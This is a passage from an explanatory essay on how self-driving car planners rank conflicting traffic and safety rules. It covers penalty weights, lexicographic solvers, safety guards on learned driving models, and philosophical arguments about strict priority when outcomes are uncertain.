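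The car then needs a fallback manoeuvre, a pre-set action such as stopping or pulling over. A fallback that suits a software fault on an empty road may be bad in a crash. If the car braked gently, at 3 m/s², it would hit the pedestrian at about 44 km/h instead of the 32 km/h possible with full braking.

Gerdes and Thornton simulated a milder version of the problem, in which a car on a two-lane road with a shoulder met an obstacle blocking its lane. When both lane boundaries were hard constraints, the car obeyed every rule but stopped and stayed there, adding to the obstruction for traffic behind it. Planners that filter whole manoeuvres can get stuck in the same way. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, describe one that looks up the local traffic rules and disables overtaking in a no-passing zone.

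When Gerdes and Thornton let the car cross the boundaries with a penalty, it could go around. They suggested a low penalty for entering the other lane where overtaking is legal, with a hard constraint against hitting other vehicles so that the car would wait for a gap. Where it could not see far enough ahead, it could use the shoulder.

### Limits with a price

The boundaries had become soft constraints, which the planner may cross by paying a penalty. Suppose $g(x)$ measures how far path $x$ goes beyond a limit. A hard constraint requires $g(x) \le 0$. A soft one requires only

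$$g(x) \le s, \qquad s \ge 0$$

and adds $\rho s^2$ to the cost, where $\rho$ is the rule's weight. For a limit of 50 km/h, a car doing 53 needs $s = 3$ and pays $9\rho$. The planner now always has an answer, provided that the remaining hard constraints are only the physical limits of the car. Gerdes and Thornton proposed to enforce the order of their three collision laws in this way, by giving the more important laws larger weights.

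But weights do not produce strict priority. Suppose a safety rule sets a minimum gap to a cyclist, in metres, and a comfort rule limits braking, in m/s². Safety has a weight of 1,000 and comfort a weight of 1. The car can either pass 0.1 metres too close or brake 4 m/s² harder than the comfort rule allows:

$$1000 \times 0.1^2 = 10 \qquad\qquad 1 \times 4^2 = 16$$

Passing too close has the lower penalty, so the software sacrifices safety for comfort. The weight of 1,000 protects safety much less than it seems to, because squaring shrinks small violations. A safety violation counts only as much as a comfort violation about 32 times its size, since 32 is roughly the square root of 1,000. If the violations were not squared, the penalty would be 100 for passing too close and 4 for braking, so the car would brake.

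Some designers may be happy with the first result. In one case in the Reasonable Crowd study, viewers preferred a slight breach of a higher rule to a serious breach of a lower one, and penalties can reproduce that preference. But the designer then has to defend how large a breach of one rule counts as equal to a breach of another, and that depends on something as trivial as the unit of measurement. If the software measured the gap in centimetres and kept the same weight, the penalty for passing too close would be 100,000 and the car would brake.

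### Why no weight is large enough

In the cyclist example, raising the weight above 1,600 would make the car brake. But if the car would pass only 1 centimetre too close, the weight has to exceed 160,000, and for 1 millimetre it has to exceed 16 million. However large the weight, some safety violation is small enough for comfort to outweigh it.

Very large weights also make the problem hard to solve. Many solvers start with a rough path and improve it in small steps, moving in whichever direction reduces the total penalty fastest. With weights of 100 million and 1, the penalty is shaped like a gorge with almost vertical walls and an almost flat floor. Steps short enough to avoid bouncing between the walls make hardly any progress along the floor. Gerdes and Thornton warn that this can lead to rapidly changing commands or extreme actions. Rounding is another problem. Computers usually store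 numbers to about 16 significant digits, so adding a comfort penalty of 1 to a safety penalty of $10^{17}$ does not change the total.

A different formula would not solve this in general, because no real-valued score can represent strict priority over two continuous quantities. *Lexicographic Descent*, by Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, cites this result from a 1954 work by the economist Gérard Debreu.

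Suppose such a score existed, with lower scores being better. Take two options with a safety violation of 0.1, one comfortable and one not. The comfortable one must score lower, which leaves an interval between the two scores. Two options with a safety violation of 0.2 have their own interval, which must lie entirely above the first because any option at 0.1 beats any option at 0.2. The same holds for every possible safety violation. Each interval contains at least one fraction, and since the intervals don't overlap, each safety violation would need a different fraction. But safety violations can take a continuous range of values, which contains more numbers than there are fractions, so no such score can exist.

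Debreu's result does not apply to short lists. For example, the error value in *ScenicRules* can use an ordinary sum because it records only whether the car broke each rule. A planner that compares 15 candidate paths can sort them by the first rule, break ties by the second, and so on, without any weights, although the best path may not be among the 15. Computers also store only finitely many numbers, so in principle a suitable score exists for those. But such scores generally jump between values, so a solver that follows a downward slope cannot use them.

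### Solving one level at a time

Software can also apply the ranking directly. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes the usual method. The solver first minimises violation of the top rule. It then minimises violation of the second rule while holding the first at its minimum, and continues down the list. But each level is another problem to solve, with more constraints than the last, and the car needs the answer in a fraction of a second.

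*Prioritized Constraints in Optimization-Based Control* (Arnström and Garofalo, 2025) presents a faster solver and uses it in a driving controller, where it resolved conflicts among six levels of constraints in real time. The paper describes its hierarchy as a generalisation of Asimov's laws and treats the usual division into hard and soft constraints as a two-level ranking. The method always finds an answer if the top level can be satisfied, so a designer should put only the car's physical limits there.

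The fast solver requires constraints that can be written as straight-line limits. Avoiding a pedestrian does not naturally fit that form, because the car can pass on the left or on the right but not in between. A solver that makes small improvements may not get across such a gap. In the ten-metre example, if it starts from braking in lane, a slight turn of the wheel still hits the pedestrian, so it may never reach the option of steering into the wall. The car would then brake in lane, even though hitting the wall is the better choice under the three collision laws.

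Solving level by level can make this worse, because the solver ignores the lower rules while it works on the higher ones, and it may settle on a path that leaves the lower rules no room for improvement. Penlington and colleagues' method, lexicographic descent, keeps all the rules in one weighted sum but gradually increases the differences between their weights. With five rules, the weights at step $k$ are

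$$\lambda^4,\ \lambda^3,\ \lambda^2,\ \lambda,\ 1 \qquad \text{where } \lambda = (k+1)^{1/8}$$

They compared the two methods in 15 variants of a scene in which a vehicle cuts in front of the car and brakes to join a traffic jam. Their ranking put arriving on time above keeping to the lane, so the car should have moved into the free lane on its left. With the level-by-level solver, the car stayed behind the jam every time. With lexicographic descent, it changed lanes in 14 variants and did better under the ranking in 13. In one of the remaining two, the car briefly exceeded the speed limit, and in the second, the vehicle cutting in pushed it onto the shoulder. The methods tied in 117 of 150 other, more ordinary scenes.

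Penlington and colleagues proved that their weighted sum recovers strict priority as the number of steps approaches infinity. The car stopped after 480 steps, when $\lambda$ was about 2.2. Each rule then had only 2.2 times the weight of the next, and the top rule had about 22 times the weight of the bottom one, which is far from strict priority. Increasing the weights faster can cause the method to miss the best answer. In a toy problem with two rules, a fast schedule found the best answer from 2.5 per cent of starting points, while the slowest found it from all of them. However, Penlington and colleagues ran that test for a million steps, compared with the car's 480.

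### A controller with four tiers

Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, gave up strict priority to gain speed. Most of them work at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, and their controller, which they published in July 2026, is a research prototype. It sorts nine families of rules into four tiers and solves for all of them at once, using squared penalties:

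| Tier | Rule families | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Collisions; road edge | 100,000,000 |
| Regulation | Speed limit; traffic lights; route | 100,000 |
| Comfort | Braking; jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration); sideways acceleration | 100 |
| Efficiency | Following distance | 1 |

Only the physical limits on speed, steering and acceleration are hard constraints; even collision avoidance is a soft one. Hajieghrary and colleagues state that the weights provide "a penalty bias, not lexicographic priority preservation", so a large enough gain in a lower tier can still outweigh a loss in a higher one.

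As in the cyclist example, the ratio between the top two weights is 1,000 and the units matter. The controller measures closeness to other road users in square metres and distance past the road edge in metres. Its formulas penalise coming 10 centimetres inside the 3-metre collision buffer as much as exceeding the speed limit by about 67 km/h. They penalise going 10 centimetres past the road-edge limit only as much as speeding by about 11 km/h, although both rules are in the top tier. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that they did not balance the units, and suggest dividing each violation by its own threshold.

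In simulator tests on 150 scenes from recorded traffic, the controller planned the next three seconds of driving ten times a second. With the solver limited to 90 milliseconds, the median solving time was 28 milliseconds and the maximum was 104. Without the limit, the slowest solution took 5.74 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel about 80 metres.

In 11.9 per cent of cases, the solver reached its time limit and returned the best plan it had found so far. These cases were concentrated in the most difficult scenes, where the car most needed a good plan. Hajieghrary and colleagues ran the solver on a powerful workstation and have yet to test the controller on a car's own computer.

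Averaged over 16 safety and traffic rules, the controller complied 93.6 per cent of the time, compared with 93.7 per cent for the recorded human drivers. Two simpler planners scored 91.8 and 91.5 per cent. The average conceals four rules on which the controller did clearly worse than the humans. It also did worse on two comfort rules that are not among the 16, which are the last two in the table:

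| Rule | Human drivers | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| Do not cross the road edge | 99.98% | 97.12% |
| Stay on the drivable surface | 100% | 97.94% |
| Obey the speed limit | 99.50% | 97.25% |
| Keep out of bike lanes | 99.04% | 98.08% |
| Limit jerk | 96.31% | 92.57% |
| Do not brake harshly | 99.85% | 97.02% |

The controller also scored about 10 points lower on following the recorded path and route, but those rules measure how closely it matched the human driver, who scores 100 per cent by definition. The first two rows are more worrying because the road edge belongs to the top tier. The declines on the road-edge, drivable-surface and speed rules occurred in the half of the scenes where the controller's path differed most from the human's. Hajieghrary and colleagues attribute these declines to the car recovering from difficult situations. All the percentages are inflated because they count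 moments when a rule did not apply as compliance.

Ordering the tiers did help. With ordered tiers, the average on the 16 rules was 0.04 points below the human drivers. When the researchers gave all four tiers the same weight, it fell to 0.91 points below, and when they gave every tier the top weight of 100 million, it fell to 1.03 points below. The differences are small, but they suggest that ranking the rules by importance works better than making every rule extremely important.

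The controller also records how far it relaxed each limit, so an investigator can check its priorities afterwards. It relaxed the route limit in about 17 per cent of steps, the road-edge limit in 4.9 per cent, the collision limit in 2.5 per cent and the speed limit in 1.6 per cent. The record covers only rules the engineers put into the controller, and 12 of the 25 rules in their test, including stopping at stop signs and yielding at crosswalks, had no term of their own in it.

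### Rules for cars that learn to drive

All of these planners search for a path by minimising a function that engineers wrote. Many newer systems instead use a neural network that has learned to drive from examples or in simulation. Engineers can use written rules to train such a network, to correct its commands or to check its plans before the car carries them out.

In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) used traffic rules to train a driving model. They turned parts of the British Highway Code into three checks: driving at a safe speed, keeping a safe following distance, and giving way to pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. The model first learned to imitate a simulated driver. It then proposed four actions for each scene. Software predicted the result of each action and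 scored every relevant rule +1 if kept and −1 if broken. The model learned to favour actions that had a high average score and stayed close to what the simulated driver had done.

After the rule training, the model passed 97.6 per cent of the checks, up from 92.9 per cent. It failed every check on giving way before the training, and the best version passed them all afterwards. On icy roads, compliance with the speed rule rose from 43.6 to 100 per cent. It had been low because the driver that the model imitated had not always slowed down enough. Following distance improved much less, probably because it depends on what other vehicles do next.

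Those are large improvements, but the checks are fairly easy to pass. The car passes the test on giving way if it starts slowing down, even if it would not stop in time. Dagda and colleagues also tested the model only on about 3,600 recorded images from a simulator, so its driving decisions never affected what happened next.

The training did not teach the model any order of priority. When all three rules apply, an action that ignores a pedestrian but follows the other two rules scores about 0.33 on average, and one that gives way but breaks the other two scores about −0.33. Unless the imitation term reverses the result, training favours ignoring the pedestrian. Designers could give the pedestrian rule a larger weight, but they would have to choose that weight, as with soft constraints.

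*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains a driving model with a reward that is a weighted sum of terms for safety, traffic rules, progress and comfort. The researchers vary the weights during training and give them to the model as input, so that one model learns many driving styles. After training, they set the weights to those of a "careful driver". They can therefore change the priorities without retraining the model, but its response to the weights is learned, and its driving is not guaranteed to match them.

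A filter acts on the car's commands directly. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, left a trained driving model unchanged and added a filter, or guard, between it and the car's controls. Four rules, about obstacles, speed limits, red lights and pedestrians, limit acceleration or require braking, and a fifth limits steering at high speed. If a command breaks a limit, the guard replaces it with the nearest permitted one. If several limits apply, the guard uses the strictest.

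On 100 simulated routes with unfamiliar hazards, the guard raised the share of routes completed cleanly from 70.7 to 81.3 per cent. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3 to 3.0 per cent of routes. But the share of routes on which the car drove too slowly rose from 72.3 to 92.0 per cent, and it ran out of time more often. On familiar routes, where the model already drove well, the guard slightly lowered the model's scores.

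The guard can apply the strictest limit because the first four rules never conflict. Braking harder satisfies all of them or brings the car closer to doing so. That would change if the designers added a rule about a lorry close behind. In the ten-metre example, the guard would make the car brake, but no rule would make it swerve to save the pedestrian. The car would therefore usually act like one that puts fault or its own passenger first, although nobody had chosen either order. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues point out that the guard cannot produce a safe path that the model never proposed. When the model steered into the oncoming lane and no permitted command remained, the guard stopped the car.

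Waymo combines training with a final check. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned driver that practises in simulation, where a second model, the Critic, helps to reward and penalise it. On the road, a separate layer of software checks each path the driver generates. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), this layer applies physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. In an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs the company's onboard software, argued that rivals take a risk by relying on a single AI system, because even the best models "still hallucinate". Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, but the results from the guard suggest that a separate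 check can prevent some collisions.

Waymo describes the checking layer as AI-based too, so the backstop is not simply a list of hard-coded rules. Waymo does not explain in either of its two accounts what this layer does when every available path risks a collision. If it only rejects paths, it will reject all of them in the ten-metre example, and the car's fallback manoeuvre will determine who is hit.

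## Strict priority when outcomes are uncertain

In the ten-metre example, the planner can predict exactly what each action will hit, but a car in ordinary traffic can only estimate probabilities. It might estimate, for instance, that passing a cyclist carries a 0.9 in a million chance of hitting them. A ranking of outcomes doesn't specify how to treat these probabilities, so designers have to add a rule for this, and some philosophers argue that strict priority fails whichever rule they add.

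A rule could forbid any manoeuvre that will in fact hit someone, but the car does not know beforehand which manoeuvres those are. The right choice is also not always the one that would have turned out best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* quotes a case from the philosopher Frank Jackson, in which a doctor can treat a minor skin complaint with one of three drugs. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which. One of them would give the best result, but the doctor should obviously prescribe A.

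### The argument from risk

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argued from this kind of uncertainty against moral theories that contain absolute prohibitions. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extended the argument to any theory in which one consideration outweighs any amount of another, including one that ranks a car's rules in strict priority. Let the top rule be "do not hit a pedestrian or cyclist", and let $p$ be the probability that a manoeuvre will break it. The argument then goes as follows.

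1. If the car has a safe alternative, strict priority forbids any manoeuvre that is certain to break the top rule, however much it would gain on lower rules.
2. On the road, $p$ is almost never exactly 0 or exactly 1.
3. The rule must therefore forbid a manoeuvre whenever $p$ is above 0, only when $p$ is 1, or whenever $p$ is above some risk threshold $t$ between the two.
4. If any chance is enough, the rule forbids nearly everything.
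5. If only certainty is enough, the rule almost never applies.
6. If a threshold decides, the rule permits manoeuvres one at a time that it forbids together.
7. None of these results is acceptable, so designers should give up strict priority.

Line 4 is the familiar problem of the car that will not leave the driveway. It is more serious for a ranked list than it first appears, because lower rules usually affect the choice through ties. Most paths tie at zero on the top rules, but probabilities remove those ties. If driving down a street carries a 0.9 in a million chance of hitting someone at 50 km/h and a 0.2 in a million chance at 30 km/h, then 30 km/h ranks higher under the top rule. For the same reason, 10 km/h ranks above 30, and staying parked ranks above 10. Rules about delay and comfort hardly ever affect the choice, because two paths hardly ever carry exactly the same risk.

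Treating a collision as infinitely bad does not help a car choose between actions that all carry some risk of one. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, describes a doctor choosing between three medicines, each with a different chance of killing the patient. If a death is infinitely bad, all three medicines have the same infinite expected loss, and the doctor has no reason to choose the safest. Similarly, a car would have no reason to prefer hard braking to gentle braking unless one of them made a collision impossible.

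Under line 5, a car could overtake on a blind bend despite a 99 per cent chance of a collision, if that saved enough time. Nobody defends this, so most of the debate is about thresholds.

Line 6 depends on a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". If it is right to do A whether or not you do B, and right to do B whether or not you do A, then it is right to do both. The principle does not apply to a bomb with two wires where cutting either one is safe but cutting both would set it off, because each cut is safe only if the other wire is left intact. It does apply to two cars passing two cyclists in different parts of a city.

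### A million manoeuvres

Suppose the risk threshold is one in a million per manoeuvre. Passing a cyclist at 0.9 in a million is below it, so the car may pass. Two independent passes together carry about 1.8 in a million, which is already above it. For a million passes, the chance of hitting at least one cyclist is

$$1-\left(1-0.9\times10^{-6}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 1-e^{-0.9}\approx 0.59$$

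A thousand cars that each pass 100 cyclists a day would make a million passes in ten days and hit about 33 people in a year. The one-in-a-million threshold permits each pass on its own, but it forbids the fleet's first ten days of driving as a whole, because the chance of hitting at least one person in that time is 59 per cent.

Huemer's own example is a criminal court. Suppose it is always wrong to punish someone known to be innocent. Even if courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the permitted risk, the chance of punishing at least one innocent person over millions of trials will almost certainly be far above that risk.

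A designer could apply the threshold to the combined risk of everything the fleet does. To keep a million passes below one in a million, each pass could carry a risk of only about one in a trillion, which no car could achieve or even measure. The risk allowed per pass would also depend on facts unrelated to the cyclist. A company with 10,000 cars would have to keep the risk from each car to about a tenth of what a company with 1,000 could allow, and it could avoid this by splitting into ten companies. Huemer finds the same oddity in court, where one jury might need to be 95 per cent sure of guilt and another 99 per cent, because the second had already convicted someone who might be innocent.

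A regulator could sensibly limit injuries per million kilometres, which would treat small and large fleets alike. But some injuries would still be expected from a fleet that met the limit, so the limit would not be an absolute prohibition.

Another repair is to limit the risk to each person instead of the total. Most of the million passes involve different cyclists, so this permits the fleet to drive. But a cyclist whom two of the cars pass on the same morning faces a risk of 1.8 in a million, and the clash returns for that person. Huemer also shows that this version can favour much worse actions, as long as chance determines who is harmed. Suppose the limit were 10 per cent. A car could not take an 11 per cent chance of hitting one pedestrian, but it could drive into a group of eleven people and be certain to hit one of them at random, because each would face a risk of only about 9 per cent.

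### Harm that nobody intends

The doctrine of double effect, which caused problems in the smart home, offers a way to deny that every manoeuvre carries some chance of breaking the top rule. In its absolute form, the doctrine forbids people to harm the innocent intentionally, but can allow harm that they foresee but do not intend. People are often unsure what their actions will cause, but they usually know what they are trying to do. If the top rule is about intentions, the probability of breaking it in ordinary driving may be zero.

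Huemer objects that people can have intentions they are unaware of, though a defender of the doctrine could restrict the rule to conscious intentions. A harder case for the doctrine is deliberately harming someone who may be innocent, such as an apparent attacker. The doctrine's defender then has to decide how probable innocence must be before the prohibition applies, and so faces the same three choices again.

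A car rarely faces that choice, and on the road the doctrine's fault is that it forbids too little. Engineers who program a car to pass cyclists at arm's length and 80 km/h do not intend to hit any of them. In the ten-metre example, nobody wants the pedestrian, the passenger or the other driver hurt, and hurting them would not help the car achieve anything, so the doctrine's ban on intended harm rules out none of the three actions. Designers would need a separate rule about how much unintended risk the car may impose, and the same argument would apply to that rule.

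### One choice at a time

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney keeps the threshold and argues that it need not be arbitrary. The argument uses stochastic dominance, a way of comparing gambles without multiplying values by probabilities. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The $2 ticket dominates because both give a 50 per cent chance of at least $1 but only the $2 ticket gives any chance of $2, even though the $1 ticket pays more if the coin lands heads.

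Tarsney's main example is a person who may have promised to help a friend paint a house and would rather go to a game. The same structure fits a car that detects an object ahead and cannot tell whether it is a person or a plastic bag:

| Action | If it is a person | If it is a bag |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | Best: the car keeps its duty | Third best: a needless stop |
| Drive on | Worst: the car hits someone | Second best: no delay |

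If the chance that the object is a person is 50 per cent, braking dominates because it is as likely as driving on to give at least the second-best result and more likely to give the best. If the chance is 49 per cent, neither option dominates, because driving on has a 51 per cent chance of giving at least the second-best result and braking has only a 49 per cent chance. The threshold in this simple case is 50 per cent. It falls to 40 per cent if there is also a one-in-three chance that driving on past a bag would turn out worse than stopping, for example because of a queue around the corner.

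A car that drove on with a 49 per cent chance of hitting a person would be unacceptably dangerous. Tarsney recognises that the threshold is too lax for serious duties, such as a judge's duty not to punish the innocent, and treats it as a minimum to which other principles may add. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) also argues that dominance is much more demanding when people are uncertain enough about the other things that affect the value of their options. The threshold can then come arbitrarily close to zero, and it varies with how serious the breach is and how much must be given up to avoid it. This suits driving much better, but the rule then works much like a calculation of expected loss.

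Tarsney responds to the conflict between single and combined acts by denying that the combination has a moral status of its own. Each choice has to pass the test, and a series of permissible choices is permissible whatever its total risk. In a problem case from Smith and Jackson, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop them only by shooting them. Each may be a murderer or an innocent person who has not noticed the danger. If the risk of killing an innocent person is just below the threshold for each skier, Tarsney's view allows you to shoot both with separate bullets. But if you can only shoot both with one bullet, his view forbids it, because the risk of that single choice is above the threshold. Tarsney admits that this is extremely counterintuitive.

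The threshold creates a particular problem for hard-coded rules. When a million human drivers each pass one cyclist, each driver makes a separate choice that falls below the threshold. A company that approves a rule for passing cyclists makes a single choice that covers a million passes, and it cannot approve some passes and refuse others. If the threshold applies to that choice, the company is not permitted to release the software, even though its cars would drive exactly as the humans are permitted to drive.

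Tarsney gives a similar argument against absolute prohibitions in general. If you may take a 1 per cent risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others, then it seems you may do so a thousand times, with different people each time, although someone innocent will almost certainly die. It should not matter whether you press a thousand buttons separately or one master button with the same effect. Similar small steps lead to the conclusion that you may knowingly kill ten named people to save 10,000. Tarsney thinks the least implausible place to stop is between making a thousand separate choices and making a single choice, which is also the difference between the drivers and the company.

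### Risks small enough to ignore

*Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2017) defends strict priorities with tools from decision theory. As Martin Smith describes the proposal, a decision-maker ignores any outcome that is improbable enough, adjusts the remaining probabilities, and then applies the ranking to the expected results of each option. If a car ignored a 0.9 in a million chance of hitting the cyclist, passing and waiting would tie on the top rule, and the car could use the lower rules to choose between them.

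The result depends on how the software divides up the outcomes. Suppose passing a cyclist takes five seconds and carries a 5 in a million chance of a collision. That is above the threshold of one in a million, so the car should wait. But if the planner treats a collision in each tenth of a second as a separate outcome, it has 50 outcomes with a probability of about 0.1 in a million each, and it ignores them all because each is below the threshold. Smith makes the same point with a visitor to a quarantine ward, who is likely to catch the disease within an hour but very unlikely to catch it in any particular second.

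Grouping equally bad outcomes does not solve this. A manoeuvre with a 2.7 in a million chance of hitting one person would then be over the threshold. Another manoeuvre might have a 0.9 in a million chance of hitting one person, the same chance of hitting two and the same chance of hitting three. The second manoeuvre is clearly worse, but the software would ignore all three outcomes because they differ in severity, so each is counted separately and falls below the threshold.

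Lee-Stronach proposes comparing each outcome with the most likely outcome of the same action, and ignoring it only if it is much less probable, so the car never ignores every possible outcome. However, the verdict can still depend on how engineers divide up the safe outcomes. Suppose the threshold is a ratio of one in a million and a collision has a probability of 0.9 in a million. If "the car passes safely" is one outcome with a probability of nearly 1, the collision falls below the threshold and the car ignores it. If the planner instead simulates 1,000 equally likely safe paths, each has a probability of about 0.001, and the collision is 0.0009 times as likely as any of them, which is far above the threshold. So two companies could use the same threshold and agree about the danger, but only one company's car would pass the cyclist.

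Smith instead separates how probable an outcome is from how abnormal it is. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. When a sober driver takes a well-maintained car on a short trip to the pharmacy, a fatal crash would need such an explanation, perhaps that someone had tampered with the brakes or that a person ran out in front of the car. The driver may therefore ignore the possibility of a crash and fetch a friend's headache pills, even if lives have strict priority over headaches. Catching a disease in a quarantine ward without protection needs no special explanation, however briefly the visitor is unprotected, so the visitor may not ignore that possibility.

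Smith gives each outcome a degree of abnormality $ab$, where 0 is perfectly normal, and the degree for "X or Y" is

$$ab(X \text{ or } Y)=\min\{ab(X),\,ab(Y)\}$$

Splitting an outcome into smaller parts can no longer make every part negligible, because at least one part will be as normal as the whole. In effect, Smith denies that a threshold must be a level of probability.

The formula also removes the clash for the fleet, but with a serious drawback. If hitting a cyclist would be abnormal on each of a million passes, then hitting at least one cyclist is equally abnormal, because the minimum of a million equal numbers is that number. The company may therefore ignore the collision both on each pass and for the whole fleet, even though the probability of at least one collision over the million passes is 59 per cent. Smith finds it troubling that a likely harm can count as negligible, and suggests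 a stricter threshold when the stakes are high. Smith also treats ignoring such a risk as permissible, never compulsory, but a company choosing software for its fleet would welcome that permission.

A pedestrian running out is one of Smith's examples of an event that would explain a crash. On a normal street, a car might therefore be entitled to drive at 50 km/h and ignore the person in the ten-metre example until they step out. Outside a school at drop-off time, a child running out is normal enough that the car would have to slow down. Many people drive roughly this way. By contrast, a purely random fault, like one poisoned pill in a huge pile, needs no special explanation and so is never negligible in Smith's system. If a car's brakes had such a fault once in a billion uses, strict priority would require the car to stay parked. Engineers would find it very strange to worry about that fault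 and ignore the 59 per cent.

### Ranking risks instead of outcomes

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, agrees with the critics that no theory that judges an act only by its own level of risk can simultaneously give a verdict on every act, permit some risks, forbid others that fall short of certainty, and always treat morally equivalent acts alike. Such a theory also has a problem when every option exceeds its risk threshold. In the ten-metre example, each action carries at least a 0.14 chance of seriously injuring someone, so a threshold of one in a million forbids them all and gives the car no reason to prefer the safest.

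Lee-Stronach's remedy is to compare the available acts by applying strict priority to their expected results. This always produces an instruction, even when a collision is unavoidable. It has the drawback described under line 4, since, as Lee-Stronach recognises, any chance of doing right, however slight, then outweighs any certain good. The defence is that good results may have value only if the person who produces them wrongs no one in doing so. It is plausible that a passenger's punctual arrival counts for nothing if the car ran someone over to achieve it, but much less plausible that it counts for nothing because the car took a one-in-a-billion risk.

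A less strict version puts a ceiling on the value of lesser goods. Suppose hitting a cyclist counts as a loss of 1 and no amount of saved time can be worth more than 0.5. The car may never choose to hit someone to save time, but it may take a 0.9 in a million risk of doing so to save a minute, provided the minute is worth more than 0.0000009. Lee-Stronach asks why one person's benefit should be worth less because other people benefit too. A company that adds up the benefits across its fleet before applying the ceiling, however, should not let its cars pass, because over a million passes the expected loss is 0.9 and all the saved time is worth at most 0.5.

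Engineers have mostly been less worried about prohibitions and more interested in how much risk each path creates. Once the planner works with risks, designers can rank them, limit them or add them up, and these methods lead to different driving even when no crash is imminent. Take some invented risks of serious injury, per million passes, for a car overtaking a cyclist on a two-way road:

| Position | Cyclist | Oncoming driver | Passenger | Total |
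|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Middle of the lane | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Close to the centre line | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.10 |

If the cyclist's safety has strict priority, the car drives close to the centre line, which reduces the cyclist's risk by 0.10 but increases other people's by 0.50. A risk limit of one in a million per person allows all three positions, so the choice depends on lower-priority rules, which might lead to the smoothest path. Goodall's sum of severity times probability is lowest in the middle of the lane.

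The case for managing risk in this way is strongest in ordinary driving. A car may never meet the ten-metre example, but it distributes risk between other people every time it chooses a gap, a speed or a position in its lane. Using a total also avoids the clash between single acts and fleets. Huemer proposes that if a breach that is certain to happen has weight $W$, a chance $p$ of that breach should have weight $p \times W$. If a death is valued at the official $14.2 million, a 0.9 in a million risk of death costs about $13, which is more than saving a passenger a few seconds is worth. For a million passes, both the cost and the benefit are a million times larger, so the answer is the same. But $W$ has to be finite, so some amount of saved time would justify a certain death. Huemer accepts this, and thinks a large enough $W$ can still protect rights in all but extreme circumstances.

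### Planning from other people's point of view

A risk estimate also depends on whose risk the planner considers. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) point out in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that most planners consider danger only from the car's own perspective. A collision can be much worse for a cyclist than for the people in the car. Other road users may also find it harder to predict what the car will do, for example when it approaches through their blind spot.

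Tolksdorf and colleagues discuss an earlier planner that minimised risk according to four ethical principles, which its designers said would distribute risk fairly. Critics replied that the designers had taken some of the principles out of context and that the principles could conflict. Such a conflict arises in the ten-metre example, where minimising the total risk sends the car into the wall but minimising the highest individual risk sends it into the oncoming car. A planner that used both principles would need a weight for each. Tolksdorf and colleagues object instead that the earlier planner ignored differences between perspectives.

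Their planner defines risk as the expected severity of a collision. For each other road user $o$, it estimates the risk from the car's perspective, $R_{\text{car},o}$, and from that person's perspective, $R_{o,\text{car}}$. At any one moment in the plan, the collective risk cost is

$$J=\frac{w}{2N}\sum_{o=1}^{N}\left(R_{\text{car},o}+R_{o,\text{car}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of other road users and $w$ sets how much risk counts against following the route at the desired speed. The planner adds up these costs over the next few seconds. The researchers compared this collective setting with an egoistic one, which used only the car's perspective, and an altruistic one, which used only everyone else's.

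They simulated 683 scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions and the rest on a highway or where traffic merges. They ran each scenario once with the egoistic setting and three times each with the collective and altruistic settings, assuming low, moderate or high uncertainty among other road users about what the car would do. Compared with the egoistic car, the collective car reduced the average risk cost to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent and increased its own by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. In one left turn, the egoistic car went ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective and altruistic cars let it pass. In a merging scenario, the collective car took a narrow gap if others could predict its movements well, and waited for a larger gap if they could not.

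The altruistic setting had the highest overall risk, because it put the car itself in much more danger without consistently protecting other people much better than the collective setting did. At T-junctions, the altruistic car also averaged only 46 to 51 metres of travel, depending on the level of uncertainty, compared with about 52 metres for the other two settings. In the other scenarios, it sometimes travelled further. The higher overall risk is some evidence against giving other people's safety complete priority over the passenger's, at least in normal traffic.

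The percentages are based on the planner's own estimates of risk, not on actual injuries. The researchers set by hand how uncertain other road users were about what the car would do, because models of how people predict an automated car are still at an early stage. The other vehicles followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car. Real drivers might brake when it pulled out, or take advantage of a car that always gave way.

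This planner weighs risk against progress instead of applying strict priority. It sets no upper limit on the risk to a cyclist and has no rule that puts people before progress. Dividing by $N$ also makes the penalty for endangering one person depend on how many other road users are present. If a cyclist is alone with the car, the risk of a collision between them gets the full weight $w$. If there are also nine distant vehicles that the car cannot hit, the same risk gets a tenth of that weight, so slowing down reduces the total penalty by less. A designer could correct this by summing the risks instead of averaging them, or by raising $w$, but someone would still have to decide how much progress a given risk is worth.

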